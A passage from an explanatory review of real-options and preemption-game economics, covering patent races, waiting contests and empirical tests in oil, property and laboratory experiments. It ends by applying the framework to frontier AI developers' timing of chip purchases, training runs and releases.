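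When there are several rivals, their chances add together. If α is 1.5 for each of ten rivals, the trigger is 1.06 times break-even. As the number of rivals grows, the trigger approaches break-even.

Secrecy about costs therefore makes equal firms invest later than they would if they knew each other's costs, though still earlier than a firm with no rival. Each time the prize reaches a new high and the rival still does not invest, a firm learns that its rival's cost is higher than it had thought, so its own opportunity becomes more valuable. That opportunity becomes worthless as soon as the rival invests.

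### Progress that a rival cannot see

Research firms may also hide their progress. In *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011), two firms each pay a running cost, and each firm's invention improves by random amounts at random times. Either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. These firms therefore choose when to stop researching and file, whereas Weeds's firms choose when to start.

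Each firm files once its invention is good enough, and that standard falls over time. Early on, the rival has probably made little progress, so a firm can wait for an improvement at little risk. If the rival still hasn't filed after several years, it may well be one small improvement away from doing so, so the firm is willing to file a weaker invention.

If the firms could see each other's progress, they would file sooner. Each would have a reason to file just before its rival was ready to, so the standard for filing would immediately fall to a low level. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that the race would then end by the time the two firms' average progress reached the level that the standard approaches only in the long run under secrecy. When each firm's payoff depends only on its own progress, the firms file earlier than they would as one team even under secrecy, so the delay that secrecy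 causes brings them closer to what they would choose together.

This means that stronger patents may delay the publication of inventions if research is expensive compared with developing the product. Stronger patents make it more valuable to file now, but also more valuable to wait for a better invention, and Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the second effect is larger in this case. The result depends on each firm knowing how much the other is spending on research, even though it cannot see the other's results. If a firm could hide its spending too, its rival would not know whether there was a race at all.

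A rival's effect also depends on how discovery works. In Balmaceda's model of gradual learning, several firms can adopt similar ideas, so there is no single prize. He counts any change that lowers a firm's profits, whether or not it adopts the idea, as more competition. More competition generally makes a firm spend longer on research before it decides, so a rival tends to delay adoption, the opposite of its effect on the start of a patent race. Competition may raise or lower the chance that a firm eventually adopts, depending mainly on how it changes the gain from the new idea over the firm's existing business.

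### Investments that help the rival

Mason and Weeds found that more uncertainty can make the leader invest slightly earlier when the follower's arrival helps the leader. In one example, the leader's income rises by a fifth when the follower arrives, the follower earns half of what a lone firm would, and the interest rate is 5 percent. With no uncertainty and no growth, the leader invests at break-even. By their formula, its trigger is about 0.4 percent below break-even at a volatility of 0.11, returns to break-even at about 0.16, and keeps rising as volatility increases further.

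The benefits firms get from each other's investment matter more for joint delay. By the condition in the previous section, if volatility is high enough, both firms can hold back whenever each would earn more by investing together than a leader earns once a follower has invested. Mason and Weeds expect joint delay in phone networks, in recording formats that need a common standard, and between manufacturers and their suppliers. Mason and Weeds expect a race where two incompatible systems compete, as VHS and Betamax video recorders did, because the early leader tends to stay ahead.

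### Learning from a rival and copying it

An oil company may put off drilling until it sees what its neighbour finds. If the neighbour thinks the same way, neither drills. This is the opposite of a race, and economists call it a war of attrition or a waiting contest.

Décamps and Mariotti (2004), in *Investment timing and learning externalities*, studied two firms considering a project that is either good for both or bad for both. Each firm knows only its own investment cost. If the project is bad, public bad news may arrive at any time, so both firms grow more confident while none arrives. A firm can also learn by watching its rival invest. The first to invest therefore pays for information that its rival gets for free, and the result is a waiting contest.

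Cheap imitation has a similar effect. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) models a market in which the second firm pays less to enter and takes half of the leader's sales. Suppose the first firm pays 100 and the second pays 60, the interest rate is 4 percent, and the market's yearly profit has no expected growth and a volatility of 0.2. A firm with no rival would enter when yearly profit reached 8. With a rival, neither firm enters until it reaches 16, because the leader expects to share the market at once.

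Even then, each firm hopes that the other will go first. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm enters at random, at a rate that makes its rival indifferent between entering and waiting. That rate is

(own share of yearly profit − interest on the leader's cost)/(leader's cost − follower's cost)

When the market pays 20, a firm's share is 10, so each firm's entry rate is (10 − 4)/40, or 15 percent a year. If profits stay the same, the first entry takes a little over three years on average. If the second firm paid only 40, the rate would fall to 10 percent and the average wait would rise to five years.

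A waiting contest arises only if the second firm's cost is far enough below the leader's, because the leader has the market to itself until the second firm arrives. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, calculated how low that cost must be. With an interest rate of 4 percent, no growth and a volatility of 0.2, the critical cost is 75 percent of the leader's if the second firm's entry would halve the leader's profit. Above that level the firms race, and below it each waits for the other. At a volatility of 0.5, the critical cost is 80 percent, so uncertainty makes a waiting contest somewhat more likely. If entry would cut the leader's profit to a third, the critical costs at the same two volatilities are about 56 and 62 percent, because having the market to oneself is then more valuable.

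The two firms' combined value is highest at the critical cost. In a race, firms invest so early that they lose the extra value of leading, while in a waiting contest they invest so late that they lose the extra value of following. Patents raise the cost of copying, so they bring forward the first product and delay the copy. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues contrast most drugs, which other firms could copy cheaply if there were no patents, with vaccines, which are hard to copy largely because the finished product does not reveal how it was made. They find that the best level of protection for society usually leads to a race, unless consumers gain a great deal from the copy.

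Later work shows that learning does not always delay the first investment. *Impact of Bayesian learning and externalities on strategic investment* (2016) covers firms that learn from the first mover and whose investments also affect each other's profits. In some cases, faster learning hastens the first investment, even though it seems to help mainly the follower. In *Learning and payoff externalities in an investment game* (Margaria, 2020), each firm also has private information about its own project and benefits from investing second. When one firm finally invests, the other invests at the same moment, so an outsider might mistake the end of a waiting contest for a sudden rush.

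### One firm is more efficient

Rent equalisation depends on the firms being the same. Suppose that in Weeds's patent race, with a discovery rate of 0.06 and a volatility of 0.2, one firm pays 1 to start research and its rival pays more. Both firms know this. Her formulas, with the two costs put in separately, give these triggers:

| Rival's cost | Efficient firm leads at | Rival follows at |
|---|---|---|
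| 1.0 | 1.98 | 4.16 |
| 1.1 | 2.26 | 4.57 |
| 1.2 | 2.61 | 4.99 |
| 1.3 | 3.02 | 5.40 |

The efficient firm leads, and it has to invest only just before its rival would. When the rival's cost is 1.2, the rival would start to prefer leading at a prize of 2.61, where leading and following are each worth 0.11 to it. For the efficient firm, leading at that point is worth 0.38 and following only 0.15. Rent equalisation still determines when the efficient firm invests, but it holds only for the weaker firm, and the stronger one keeps a profit from its advantage. Once the rival's cost reaches 1.3, the threat that it will invest first no longer affects the timing. The efficient firm then invests when the prize reaches 3.02, its own best time given when the rival will follow.

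The harsher case, where the first to invest gets everything, works the same way. If one firm's project costs 100 and the other's costs 130, the cheaper firm can wait until the project is worth almost 130 and gain nearly 30. Lambrecht and Perraudin point out that this makes secrecy less attractive to a firm with a moderate advantage, which would do better if its rival knew it was beaten. Two equal firms, however, are better off not knowing each other's costs.

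Differences between firms can also end a waiting contest. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2020), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, studied contests in which payoffs change randomly while the firms wait and the firms would get different amounts from giving in. However small these differences are, the equilibria in which firms give in at random disappear, leaving only those in which each firm follows a definite rule. This weakens the prediction of long random delays in models with identical firms, such as that of Dai and colleagues. Some delay remains, because in Dai and colleagues' model a firm that knows it will have to lead still enters later than would be best for society.

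### Investing at the same time by mistake

In the example, two identical firms in Fudenberg and Tirole's framework do not both invest when the prize first reaches 1.98. But if the opportunity first appears at a higher prize, both firms immediately want to lead, and they may both invest even though each would rather have followed.

In continuous time there is no next moment in which a firm could correct a clash, so economists picture a series of extremely short rounds. In each round, each firm invests with some probability, and the rounds continue until at least one firm has invested. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues use a rule of this kind, which fits the approach that Jacco Thijssen, Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort developed for races with uncertainty. Let L be the value of leading, F the value of following and M the value to each firm if both invest at once. The chance that both invest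 is

(L − F)/(L + F − 2M)

When the prize is 1.98, L equals F and the chance of a clash is zero. At a prize of 2.5, L is 0.27, F is 0.14 and M is −0.06, so the chance is about 26 percent. At a prize of 3, it is about 50 percent. In every case, the risk of a clash is just large enough to cancel the gain from leading, so a firm expects no more than the value of following. Rent equalisation therefore still holds on average when the race starts late, but the firms may duplicate each other's research straight away.

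Thijssen (2006), in *Non-Exclusive Real Options and the Principle of Rent-Equalisation*, thought much of the earlier work borrowed too directly from models without uncertainty and lacked sound mathematical foundations. He proved that an equilibrium exists whenever going first is an advantage, even if several uncertain quantities affect the outcome.

The table gives the effect of each change, compared with the two-firm race unless it names another case.

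| Change to the model | Direction of the effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Several firms can add capacity | Usually earlier than a monopolist, with the size of the effect in dispute | Each firm bears less of the fall in price, and a firm that waits may lose its chance to grow |
| Many rivals for one prize | Earlier, towards break-even | Any of them may invest first |
| Hidden costs | Later than with known equal costs, earlier than with no rival | A firm cannot tell exactly when its rival will move |
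| Hidden progress | Patents later than with visible progress | A firm cannot tell how close its rival is to filing |
| Gradual learning and no single prize | Adoption generally later as competition grows | Firms spend longer on research before they decide |
| A follower who helps the leader | Leader very slightly earlier in some cases | The leader gains when the follower arrives |
| Firms that gain by investing together | Later, if both hold back | Going first gives up the benefit of a joint start |
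| Learning from the rival's investment | Usually later | The second firm learns at the first firm's expense |
| Cheap imitation | Later, once imitation costs little enough | Saving on the cost outweighs a period alone in the market |
| One firm more efficient | Later | The weaker firm is slower to threaten the leader |
| Race begins at a high prize | At once, sometimes by both firms | Each wants to lead and they cannot coordinate |

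## Checking the predictions against firms and laboratory subjects

The models predict when firms invest. Testing them requires knowing when a firm could have invested but chose not to, which firms rarely announce. In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter creates the opportunity and can watch subjects turn it down. So the clearest evidence about waiting comes from students playing for small sums, and much of the best evidence about real firms comes from industries such as oil drilling, where outsiders can see the opportunities.

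### Opportunities that nobody took

A steel company that decides not to build a plant this year usually leaves no public record of the decision. An economist can list the plants that companies built and when, but not the plants they were still considering or the date when each company could first have built. A list of finished plants leaves out the companies that waited longest, so it makes companies look more impatient than they are.

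In *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2007) report an experiment that gives an idea of how large this error can be. Subjects watched a project's value change and could invest at any time, but the project might vanish at any moment. In one version, the best plan was to invest when the value was 80 percent above the cost. When subjects did invest, the value was on average 36 percent above the cost. But in 62 percent of the periods, the project vanished before the subject invested, and this was more likely when the subject was holding out for a high value. After allowing for the vanished projects, Oprea and colleagues put the average at about 60 percent above the cost.

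Their correction is a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study before they die. Suppose subjects play ten periods. In three they invest when the project's value is 20 percent above its cost, in four the project vanishes at 30 percent, and in three they invest at 60 percent. The average of the six investments is 40 percent. The method instead uses the share of remaining projects in which subjects invested at each level. At 20 percent, they invested in three out of ten. At 60 percent, they invested in all that remained, so the method assumes that they would also have waited until then in the four periods when the project vanished. That gives an average of 48 percent. The assumption is safe in a laboratory, where projects vanish at random, but less safe for real firms, which often lose or drop projects for reasons connected with their value.

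In *Real Option Exercise*, Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020) studied infill wells in North American shale gas fields, the extra wells that a company drills once it has secured the rights to the land and drilled a first well there. The first well shows when the option to drill the others began, which makes the company's waiting unusually easy to see. An earlier draft, *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment*, covers 8,725 such options and explains that economists can rarely observe both when an option begins and when a company uses it.

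Infill drilling also involves little rivalry. Nobody else can drill on the company's land, and one company's drilling does not reduce the gas its neighbours can extract. The lack of rivalry makes it easier to study waiting, but it also makes infill wells a poor place to look for races. According to the draft, economists in most industries can rarely tell whether a firm is waiting to learn from its peers or reacting to the advantage of going first.

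### Learning to wait in the laboratory

Oprea and colleagues recruited 69 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who each played 80 periods for money. In each period, a subject saw the cost of a project, between 50 and 110 points, and a line showing its value, which started equal to the cost. Five times a second, the value rose or fell by a fixed percentage, and there was a small chance that the project would vanish. A subject who invested before the project vanished earned the value minus the cost. The chance of losing the project acted as an interest rate, so the formula for a firm with no rival gives the best value at which to invest.

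The experimenters divided the subjects into four groups, with different best triggers.

| Best trigger, above cost | Subjects' average, periods 1–20 | Subjects' average, periods 61–80 |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 16% | 20% |
| 49% | 26% | 37% |
| 50% | 31% | 40% |
| 80% | 48% | 80% |

Subjects mostly invested too early at first and waited longer as they gained experience. The two middle groups were still a fifth to a quarter below the best trigger at the end. The last group's average of 80 percent matched the best trigger, but by the final block some of its subjects were waiting far too long and others not nearly long enough. Waiting a little too long barely reduced payoffs in that group, so subjects had little chance to learn from it.

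Subjects responded in the predicted direction, but less than predicted. In some groups the experimenters roughly doubled the size of each movement in value, which should have raised the average trigger by about 32 percentage points but raised it by 22. A higher chance of losing the project should have lowered the trigger by 31 points, and it fell by 20.

The subjects seem to have learned by a simple rule. They held out for more in the next period if the value rose after they invested, and settled for less if the project vanished while they were waiting. They may have reacted more strongly to missing a project than to investing too early, though the difference was not statistically significant. In simulations, reacting more strongly to missed projects brought players closer to the best trigger than equal reactions did in three of the four groups.

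*Learning to wait* (2009), the published version of the study, reported the same overall pattern. The working paper cites a survey finding that fewer than 30 percent of large companies used real-options theory, and suggests that experienced managers may get close to the right answer without it. The experiment gives this idea some support, but only for people who know the odds and get dozens of attempts with immediate results. A company may build one refinery in ten years, so its managers are probably more like the subjects in their first 20 periods, when most invested too early.

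### Oil wells, land and mines

Kellogg's *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (2014) is probably the most demanding test of the formula on real firms. He modelled a Texas oil company's choice between drilling a well now and waiting, and calculated how much its drilling should change when it expects oil prices to become more volatile. He then compared this with what companies did.

Companies' expectations of volatility are hard to observe, so Kellogg estimated them from the prices of options on oil futures. Traders pay more for an option when they expect oil prices to swing widely, so the option's price reflects how much volatility the market expects. This measure predicted drilling better than the volatility of past prices did. Companies responded to changes in expected volatility about as much as the theory predicts, and Kellogg found that a company that ignored those changes would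 lose a significant amount of money.

Many studies check only that uncertainty reduces investment. Kellogg also checked by how much, which makes it harder to explain his result by a general dislike of risk. But he looked at fields with a single operator. Where several companies drill into one reservoir, each can pump oil that the others would otherwise get, which gives them a reason to hurry. His result supports the rule for a firm with no rival but does not show what the same companies would do in a race.

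The pattern has held in newer oilfields. Dossani and Elder (2024), in *Uncertainty and investment*, used weekly data on American drilling rigs since 2012, when fracking and horizontal drilling had become widespread. They also measured uncertainty from option prices, and found that it significantly reduced drilling. Weekly data allowed them to separate the effect of uncertainty from other influences with weaker assumptions than monthly data require. But a national rig count cannot show whether any particular company drilled at the right time.

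Other tests use prices instead of dates. In 1988 James Paddock, Daniel Siegel and James Smith valued offshore oil leases as options, treating the developed oil reserve as the share and the cost of development as the exercise price. In 1993 Laura Quigg studied about 2,700 land sales in Seattle. She estimated what the best building on each plot would be worth, calculated the land's value with and without the right to wait, and compared both values with the sale price. The model with the right to wait explained prices better, and that right made up about 6 percent of the land's value on average.

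Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, call this figure relatively low. A low premium does not mean that owners should build early. In the earlier example with a cost of 100 and a volatility of 0.2, the right to invest is worth 64 when the finished project is worth 160, and investing at once would earn 60. The right to wait then accounts for about 6 percent of the option's value, yet the firm should still wait until the project is worth 200. The premium may be small just because much of the land was fairly close to its trigger. Land prices also don't show whether buyers later built at the right time.

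Closing and reopening a mine both cost money, so an owner should keep a losing mine open for a while in case the price recovers, and should not reopen a closed one at the first sign of profit. Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, tracked 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. They found the real-options model a useful description of when owners opened and shut mines, and according to Bulan and colleagues, the volatility of the gold price affected these decisions in the predicted direction. But the decision to close also depended on factors outside the model, such as circumstances particular to the company that owned the mine.

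Results outside these industries are less consistent. According to Bulan and colleagues, a 1997 study of the chemical industry by Gregory Bell and José Campa found that volatile exchange rates discouraged new capacity, while volatile demand and input prices had little effect. Studies of manufacturing firms' total investment gave mixed results. Bulan and colleagues suspect that totals hide the effect, because the theory applies to single projects, each with its own investment trigger. In copper mining, greater uncertainty seems to have encouraged investment in many mines. This is plausible because mines take years to develop, and greater uncertainty can favour an early start when construction takes a long time.

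### Three investors and one project

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, used much the same software to study rivalry. They put 72 students in groups of three, which changed every period. All three watched the same project, and each had a private cost between 50 and 80. The first to invest earned the project's value minus their own cost, and the other two got nothing. This is the winner-takes-all contest with hidden costs that Lambrecht and Perraudin had analysed for two firms. For comparison, each subject also played alone for 10 periods before the contests and 10 periods after them.

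Suppose a subject's cost is 65. Alone, the subject should wait until the project is worth either 97.5 or 117, depending on the version of the game. With two rivals, the equilibrium trigger is below 70 in both versions. The reasoning is close to that of a bidder in a sealed-bid auction, because holding out raises the profit from winning but lowers the chance of winning. If the project could not vanish, the two problems would be mathematically identical.

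The subjects behaved much as predicted. When they played alone, the median investment came at a value of about 80 in one version and 87 in the other. In groups of three, the median was about 66 or 67 in both. The gap would probably have been wider if the solo players had waited longer, since they too invested well below their best triggers. The subject with the lowest cost won about 80 percent of contests, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5 percent. When the subject with the second-lowest cost won, the two lowest costs were usually within a few points of each other.

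In groups of three, the two versions showed no clear difference. This fits the theory, in which the threat from a rival largely determines when to invest and the value of waiting hardly matters. But the versions differed in how fast the project's value grew and how likely the project was to vanish, while volatility was the same in both, so the experiment does not directly test the prediction that volatility matters less in a race.

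The subjects departed from the theory in one way that may matter outside the laboratory. They should have added a smaller margin to a high cost than to a low one, but most seem to have added about the same margin whatever the cost, which lost them very little money. The margin also shrank over time, from an initial 7 or 8 points, close to the equilibrium for players who use a fixed margin. By the 25th contest, it was about 4.4 points in one version and 2.7 in the other, according to the fitted trend, while the best fixed margin against these rivals was 7.5. Solo players had learned to wait longer with experience, but players in the contests became too quick to invest.

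The experiment is the most direct evidence that rivalry makes people invest sooner, and the version published in 2010 reaches the same main conclusions. But the design leaves out some of what happens between real firms. The software did not let anyone invest at a loss, so the experiment cannot show whether fear of a rival would push people below break-even. The losers got nothing, so nobody could profit as a follower. Nobody learned whether a rival had invested until the period was over, so nobody could react.

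### Condominiums in Vancouver

Bulan and colleagues studied the effect of competition among property developers using data on 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. They estimated how likely a developer was to start building on each site in a given month, allowing for local prices, interest rates and expected price growth. They forecast price volatility in each of seven neighbourhoods from past price movements.

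Uncertainty can delay building for reasons unrelated to options. For example, investors want a higher return on a project whose value moves with the stock market. Ordinary finance therefore predicts that volatility linked to the stock market will discourage building but volatility specific to a neighbourhood will not, whereas real-options theory predicts that both will.

An increase of one standard deviation in neighbourhood volatility reduced the chance of building in a given month by 13 percent, about the same effect as a 9 percent fall in prices. A similar increase in market volatility had the effect of a 7 percent fall in prices. Interest rates had a far larger effect, with a rise of one percentage point cutting the monthly chance of building by about half. A 2006 study of the Seattle area by Christopher Cunningham, which Bulan and colleagues cite, found that a similar rise in volatility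 reduced development by 11 percent.

Neighbourhood volatility might also matter because developers are small and risk-averse. In a larger sample from the Vancouver area, three quarters of the projects came from developers who had built fewer than 13 in three decades. A builder with everything invested in one part of town cannot easily spread the risk. Competition helps to separate this explanation from the option to wait, because the option loses value if a competitor may build first, while a developer's risk aversion should not depend on how many competitors are nearby.

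Bulan and colleagues found that volatility had less effect on when building began where a developer had more potential competitors, as models such as Grenadier's predict. For the 5 percent of projects with the most competition, neighbourhood volatility had virtually no effect. Apart from weakening the effect of volatility, competition had little effect on timing.

This is good evidence that competition erodes the option to wait, though it is less direct than the experiment. One of the paper's measures of competition counts the projects that developers built within two kilometres over the following four years. Owners of nearby sites who never built don't appear in that count or anywhere else in the data. The records don't show when a developer first had the chance to build, so the clock for every project starts in January 1979, which the authors call an arbitrary date.

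Areas with many projects may differ in other ways too. More flats change hands there, so developers may have a clearer idea of prices and less reason to worry about measured volatility. The rivalry is also milder than in a patent race, because a competitor can take a developer's customers but not its land.

### Races for drugs, disk drives and protein structures

Economists studying research races have looked more often at how hard firms work, or how fast they finish, than at when they start. In 1994 Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson published one of the most detailed studies, using internal data on the research programmes of ten large drug companies. If drug companies race, a company should change its spending on a disease when its rivals change theirs. Cockburn and Henderson found that rivals' spending was only weakly correlated once they had allowed for shared influences, such as new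 scientific opportunities.

They also found that companies tended to do better when their rivals did better. In Weeds's race, one firm's discovery ends the contest, so the other loses. Drug companies seem to have learned from each other's results, and several drugs can treat the same disease, so a company that came second could still earn a good deal. This suggests, without refuting the race models, that their assumption of a single prize poorly describes much drug research, one of the industries economists most often use to illustrate the models.

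The evidence for racing is stronger in disk drives. A 1997 study by Josh Lerner covered the industry from 1971 to 1988 and measured each firm's progress by how much data its drives could store in a given area. Firms behind the leader were more likely than the leader to bring out an improved drive. This pattern disappeared where firms had weaker reasons to race, so a general advantage of being behind is a less likely explanation. Weeds's model doesn't cover catching up, because projects in it are never partly finished. All the firms Lerner studied had already entered the industry, so the study shows how firms behave during a race, not how long they waited to join it.

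*Race to the Bottom* (2025), by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, comes closest to measuring speed. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database includes objective measures of each structure's quality and the time each team took between collecting its data and depositing the result. Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved it. Proteins that looked more important attracted more teams, who finished faster and produced lower-quality structures.

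To check whether important proteins were simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The pattern was weaker among them, so fear of being beaten probably caused at least part of the rush. This is evidence about when scientists stop working and publish, which is the decision in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, where a firm files a weaker invention because a rival may be about to file. In Weeds's model a hurried discovery is worth as much as a careful one, so the model understates the harm from a race in any field where speed makes the work worse.

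The database may also be missing some projects, because a team that gave up after another published first may never have deposited anything. But waiting is easier to observe here than in most industries, because it can be measured from the date the data were collected. Nobody has a comparable record of when a drug company could first have begun a project.

### Research spending when the future is uncertain

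Studies of how uncertainty affects research budgets have reached conflicting results. In 2001 Rajeev Goel and Rati Ram compared a group of rich countries and found that uncertainty sharply reduced spending on research and development but had only a weak effect on other investment. This would be expected if research is especially hard to reverse. A company cannot resell a failed experiment or recover the salaries that make up most of the spending.

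In a 2013 study of American companies, Luke Stein and Elizabeth Stone found that greater uncertainty reduced spending on equipment, hiring and advertising but increased spending on research. They measured uncertainty from the prices of options on each company's shares. To separate the effect of uncertainty from its causes, they used the fact that some companies are more exposed than others to swings in energy prices and exchange rates.

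The second study has a stronger design, since countries differ in many ways besides uncertainty. Its result also fits the earlier point that a company can start research without committing to what the research produces. But neither study separates initial spending on new projects from continued spending on existing ones. A company will not dismiss its scientists in every uncertain year, so its budget may be a poor guide to when it would start something new.

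### The delay that nobody has caught

Joint delay, in which both firms hold back and then invest together, is harder to find than a race. None of the studies above tests it directly. It could not have happened in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, because nobody could respond to a rival and so subjects had no reason to fear setting off a race.

Bursts of investment are easy to find but prove little, because they can have several causes. In Vancouver, the number of condominium projects peaked in 1982, 1986, 1991 and 1996. The first peak followed a steep rise in prices between mid-1980 and mid-1981, so developers may simply have reached their triggers together. Other bursts could start when one firm's investment gives the others useful information. Decaire and colleagues found that a gas company's decision to drill was strongly related to whether its neighbours had drilled, and that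 this mattered as much as volatility. In Grenadier's model, developers rush to build when demand falls. A waiting contest can also end in a burst when the first firm stops waiting.

To show that two firms had delayed jointly, an economist would need to know that both could have invested earlier, that the prize had already passed the trigger for a lone firm, and that each was holding back because of the other. The second is hard to establish even with good data, because the trigger is very sensitive to expected growth. An economist who assumed no growth might mistake a lone firm that was waiting because it expected growth for one that was afraid of starting a race.

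Economists have argued that firms find it harder to cooperate without an agreement during a boom than during a slump. Bulan and colleagues suggest that firms might therefore hold back more in slumps, when there is less competition, and invest more freely in booms. This might help explain why investment swings so much more than output over the business cycle, but they do not test it.

The nearest laboratory evidence concerns a different kind of waiting. In *War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010), subjects played 3,800 contests over who would leave an overcrowded market. The less efficient firm usually left first, and subjects gave up at times surprisingly close to those predicted, whether the experimenters described the stakes as gains or as losses. So people can play a waiting game roughly as theory predicts, but these subjects waited hoping their rival would give in, whereas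 firms in joint delay wait because they fear how a rival will respond if they invest.

An experiment on joint delay would need pairs of subjects who can see each other invest, and the second to invest must still be able to win. In Weeds's model the triggers for a race and for joint delay are far apart, so the two outcomes would be easy to tell apart. The incentive to wait would be less clear to the subjects, because waiting together can be worth only a few percent more than going first, and a subject whose rival moves first loses more than that. Since subjects in the contests of three became less patient with practice, many pairs would probably race even where both could wait in theory.

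## Describing a frontier AI developer's decision as an investment option

Developing frontier AI involves at least three decisions, whereas drilling a well involves one. A developer decides whether to commit money to chips and data centres, whether to start a large training run, and later whether to release the trained model. A good reason to wait at one step may not apply at another.

| Step | Sunk cost | What waiting teaches | What waiting costs | Can the developer undo it? |
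|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips and data centres | Lost resale value, construction, penalties for leaving contracts | How demand, chip prices and chip designs develop | Capacity to train models and serve customers | Partly, by selling or renting out the chips |
| Starting a large training run | Computing time, power and staff time | Cheaper computing, better algorithms, other people's results | Earlier revenue and what the run itself would teach | It can stop the run but not recover the money |
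| Releasing a model | Little money, but possibly lasting harm | Mainly what the developer's own tests find | Revenue and users' feedback | Only if the developer keeps control of the model |

### Chips, training runs and releases

A developer that buys chips may recover only part of the price by reselling them. Suppose that new chips of the same performance get 30 percent cheaper every year. Chips that cost 100 today will then sell for at most 70 next year, since a buyer could get new ones for that price. If demand for AI falls, the chips may sell for much less, because the most likely buyers are other AI companies with the same problem, as with the steel plant. A long rental contract can be even harder to escape, since the developer owes the payments whether or not it uses the chips. Likewise, a developer that borrowed to buy its chips must repay the loan even if it sells them at a loss.

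A developer spends the money for a training run gradually and can't recover it. It can save a partly trained model and stop, so if its managers are willing to cancel, it risks only the money for the next stage. By waiting, it may benefit from cheaper computing and other people's algorithms, but it won't learn whether its own method works at full scale, a kind of uncertainty Pindyck calls technical. Smaller runs can serve as pilots, and they are more useful the better they predict the large run's results.

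Release varies more than any other step in how far it can be reversed. A developer that runs the model on its own computers and sells access can withdraw it later, though it cannot undo what users have already done with it. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall them.

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models releases as two kinds of option. A "patch", such as a price change or some further training, is cheap and easy to reverse, while a "pivot" to a new underlying model costs more and is harder to reverse. Each has its own trigger, which would explain why developers tend to stay quiet for a while, release several small updates, and only occasionally make a big change. Debt doesn't affect the timing of patches if a new owner could easily reverse them after a takeover. It can distort the timing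 of pivots, but the loss is no larger than the cost of switching after a takeover. These are costs to the company and its lenders, and a release that costs the company little to reverse could still do permanent harm to other people.

### What improves while the developer waits

Cheaper computing, better algorithms, safety research and clearer demand are all reasons to wait. The effect of falling costs is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a training run costs 100 today, the interest rate is 10 percent, and an equally capable model will cost 50 to train next year. A developer that waits saves 60 in next year's money, made up of 10 in interest and 50 from the lower price. Leaving uncertainty aside, it should train now only if having the model a year earlier is worth more than 60. If the cost falls by 30 percent a year, the threshold is 40, and if it falls by 90 percent, the threshold is 100.

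A year's head start is worth more if rivals are further behind. Suppose the model earns 10 a month until a rival matches it and 2 a month afterwards. If the followers are three months behind, the model earns 48 in its first year, which is below the hurdle of 60. If they are nine months behind, it earns 96. In both cases, rivals will have caught up before a developer that waits a year has its model, so waiting gives up all of the first year's earnings. Leads seem to be getting shorter. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the leading providers were continuing to converge.

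The developer may also learn something from this run that makes the next one cheaper. If that saves 25, the hurdle falls from 60 to 35. The saving could be much larger if the new model can do some of the research for its successor, since each model would then speed up the development of the next.

In the standard formula, higher expected growth raises the trigger, because the firm benefits from the growth whether or not it has invested. A developer that waits does benefit from cheaper chips and published algorithms, but not from research that its own next model would have done. So faster progress is a reason to wait if it comes from the rest of the industry, and a reason to start if it depends on the developer's own models. The same applies to safety. A developer can learn some things from other people's work while it waits, but it can only study how a particular model fails once it has the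 model.

### Firms that adopt AI: pilot early, commit late

Tewari's model is about companies that use AI, but one of its assumptions matters for developers too. A company can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait. Next year's AI will be better by an uncertain amount. If the company deploys now, its system will gain only a fraction of that improvement, because upgrading the rest would mean paying for the installation again. A pilot earns nothing directly but makes the company better at using AI. A company that runs a pilot or waits sees how good the new AI is before deciding whether to deploy.

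The answer depends on the fraction captured, which Tewari writes as ρ. In the baseline example, today's AI has a capability of 1, deployment costs 2 and a pilot costs 0.12. The pilot raises the company's skill at using AI by half. The last column below gives the value of ρ, calculated with Tewari's formula, above which deploying now is best.

| Expected capability next year | Deploy now, ρ = 20% | Pilot | Wait | ρ needed to deploy now |
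|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 66% |
| 1.8 | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 48% |
| 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 73% |

When expected capability rises from 1.8 to 2.4, deploying now becomes more valuable, but the pilot's value rises far more. A system then has to capture 73 percent of the improvement to be worth installing today, up from 48 percent. Faster expected progress can therefore delay full commitment. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because the value of deploying now depends only on the average improvement, whereas a company that has kept its options open can take advantage of a large improvement and ignore a small one.

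The numbers are illustrative, and Tewari, who works at an investment firm that may hold affected investments, does not estimate ρ for any real system. The model treats competition only as a fixed cost of delay. Still, a developer could ask how much later progress each of its purchases would capture. A data centre's power connection and buildings can serve the next generation of chips, so they probably capture much of it. Today's chips capture only the part that comes from better software, and a finished model may capture very little. By this reasoning, a developer that expects fast progress should be more willing to commit early to power and buildings than to a particular generation of chips.

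### Research that advances in jumps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, Gries and Naudé (2022) model a company that pays a constant yearly sum for AGI research. At any date the company could launch what it has and earn some profit. This potential profit changes only in sudden jumps, up after a breakthrough and down after a backlash. The paper's examples include the advances in deep learning in 2006 and a 1973 British government report that led investment in AI to collapse. The company launches when the potential profit first reaches a trigger level.

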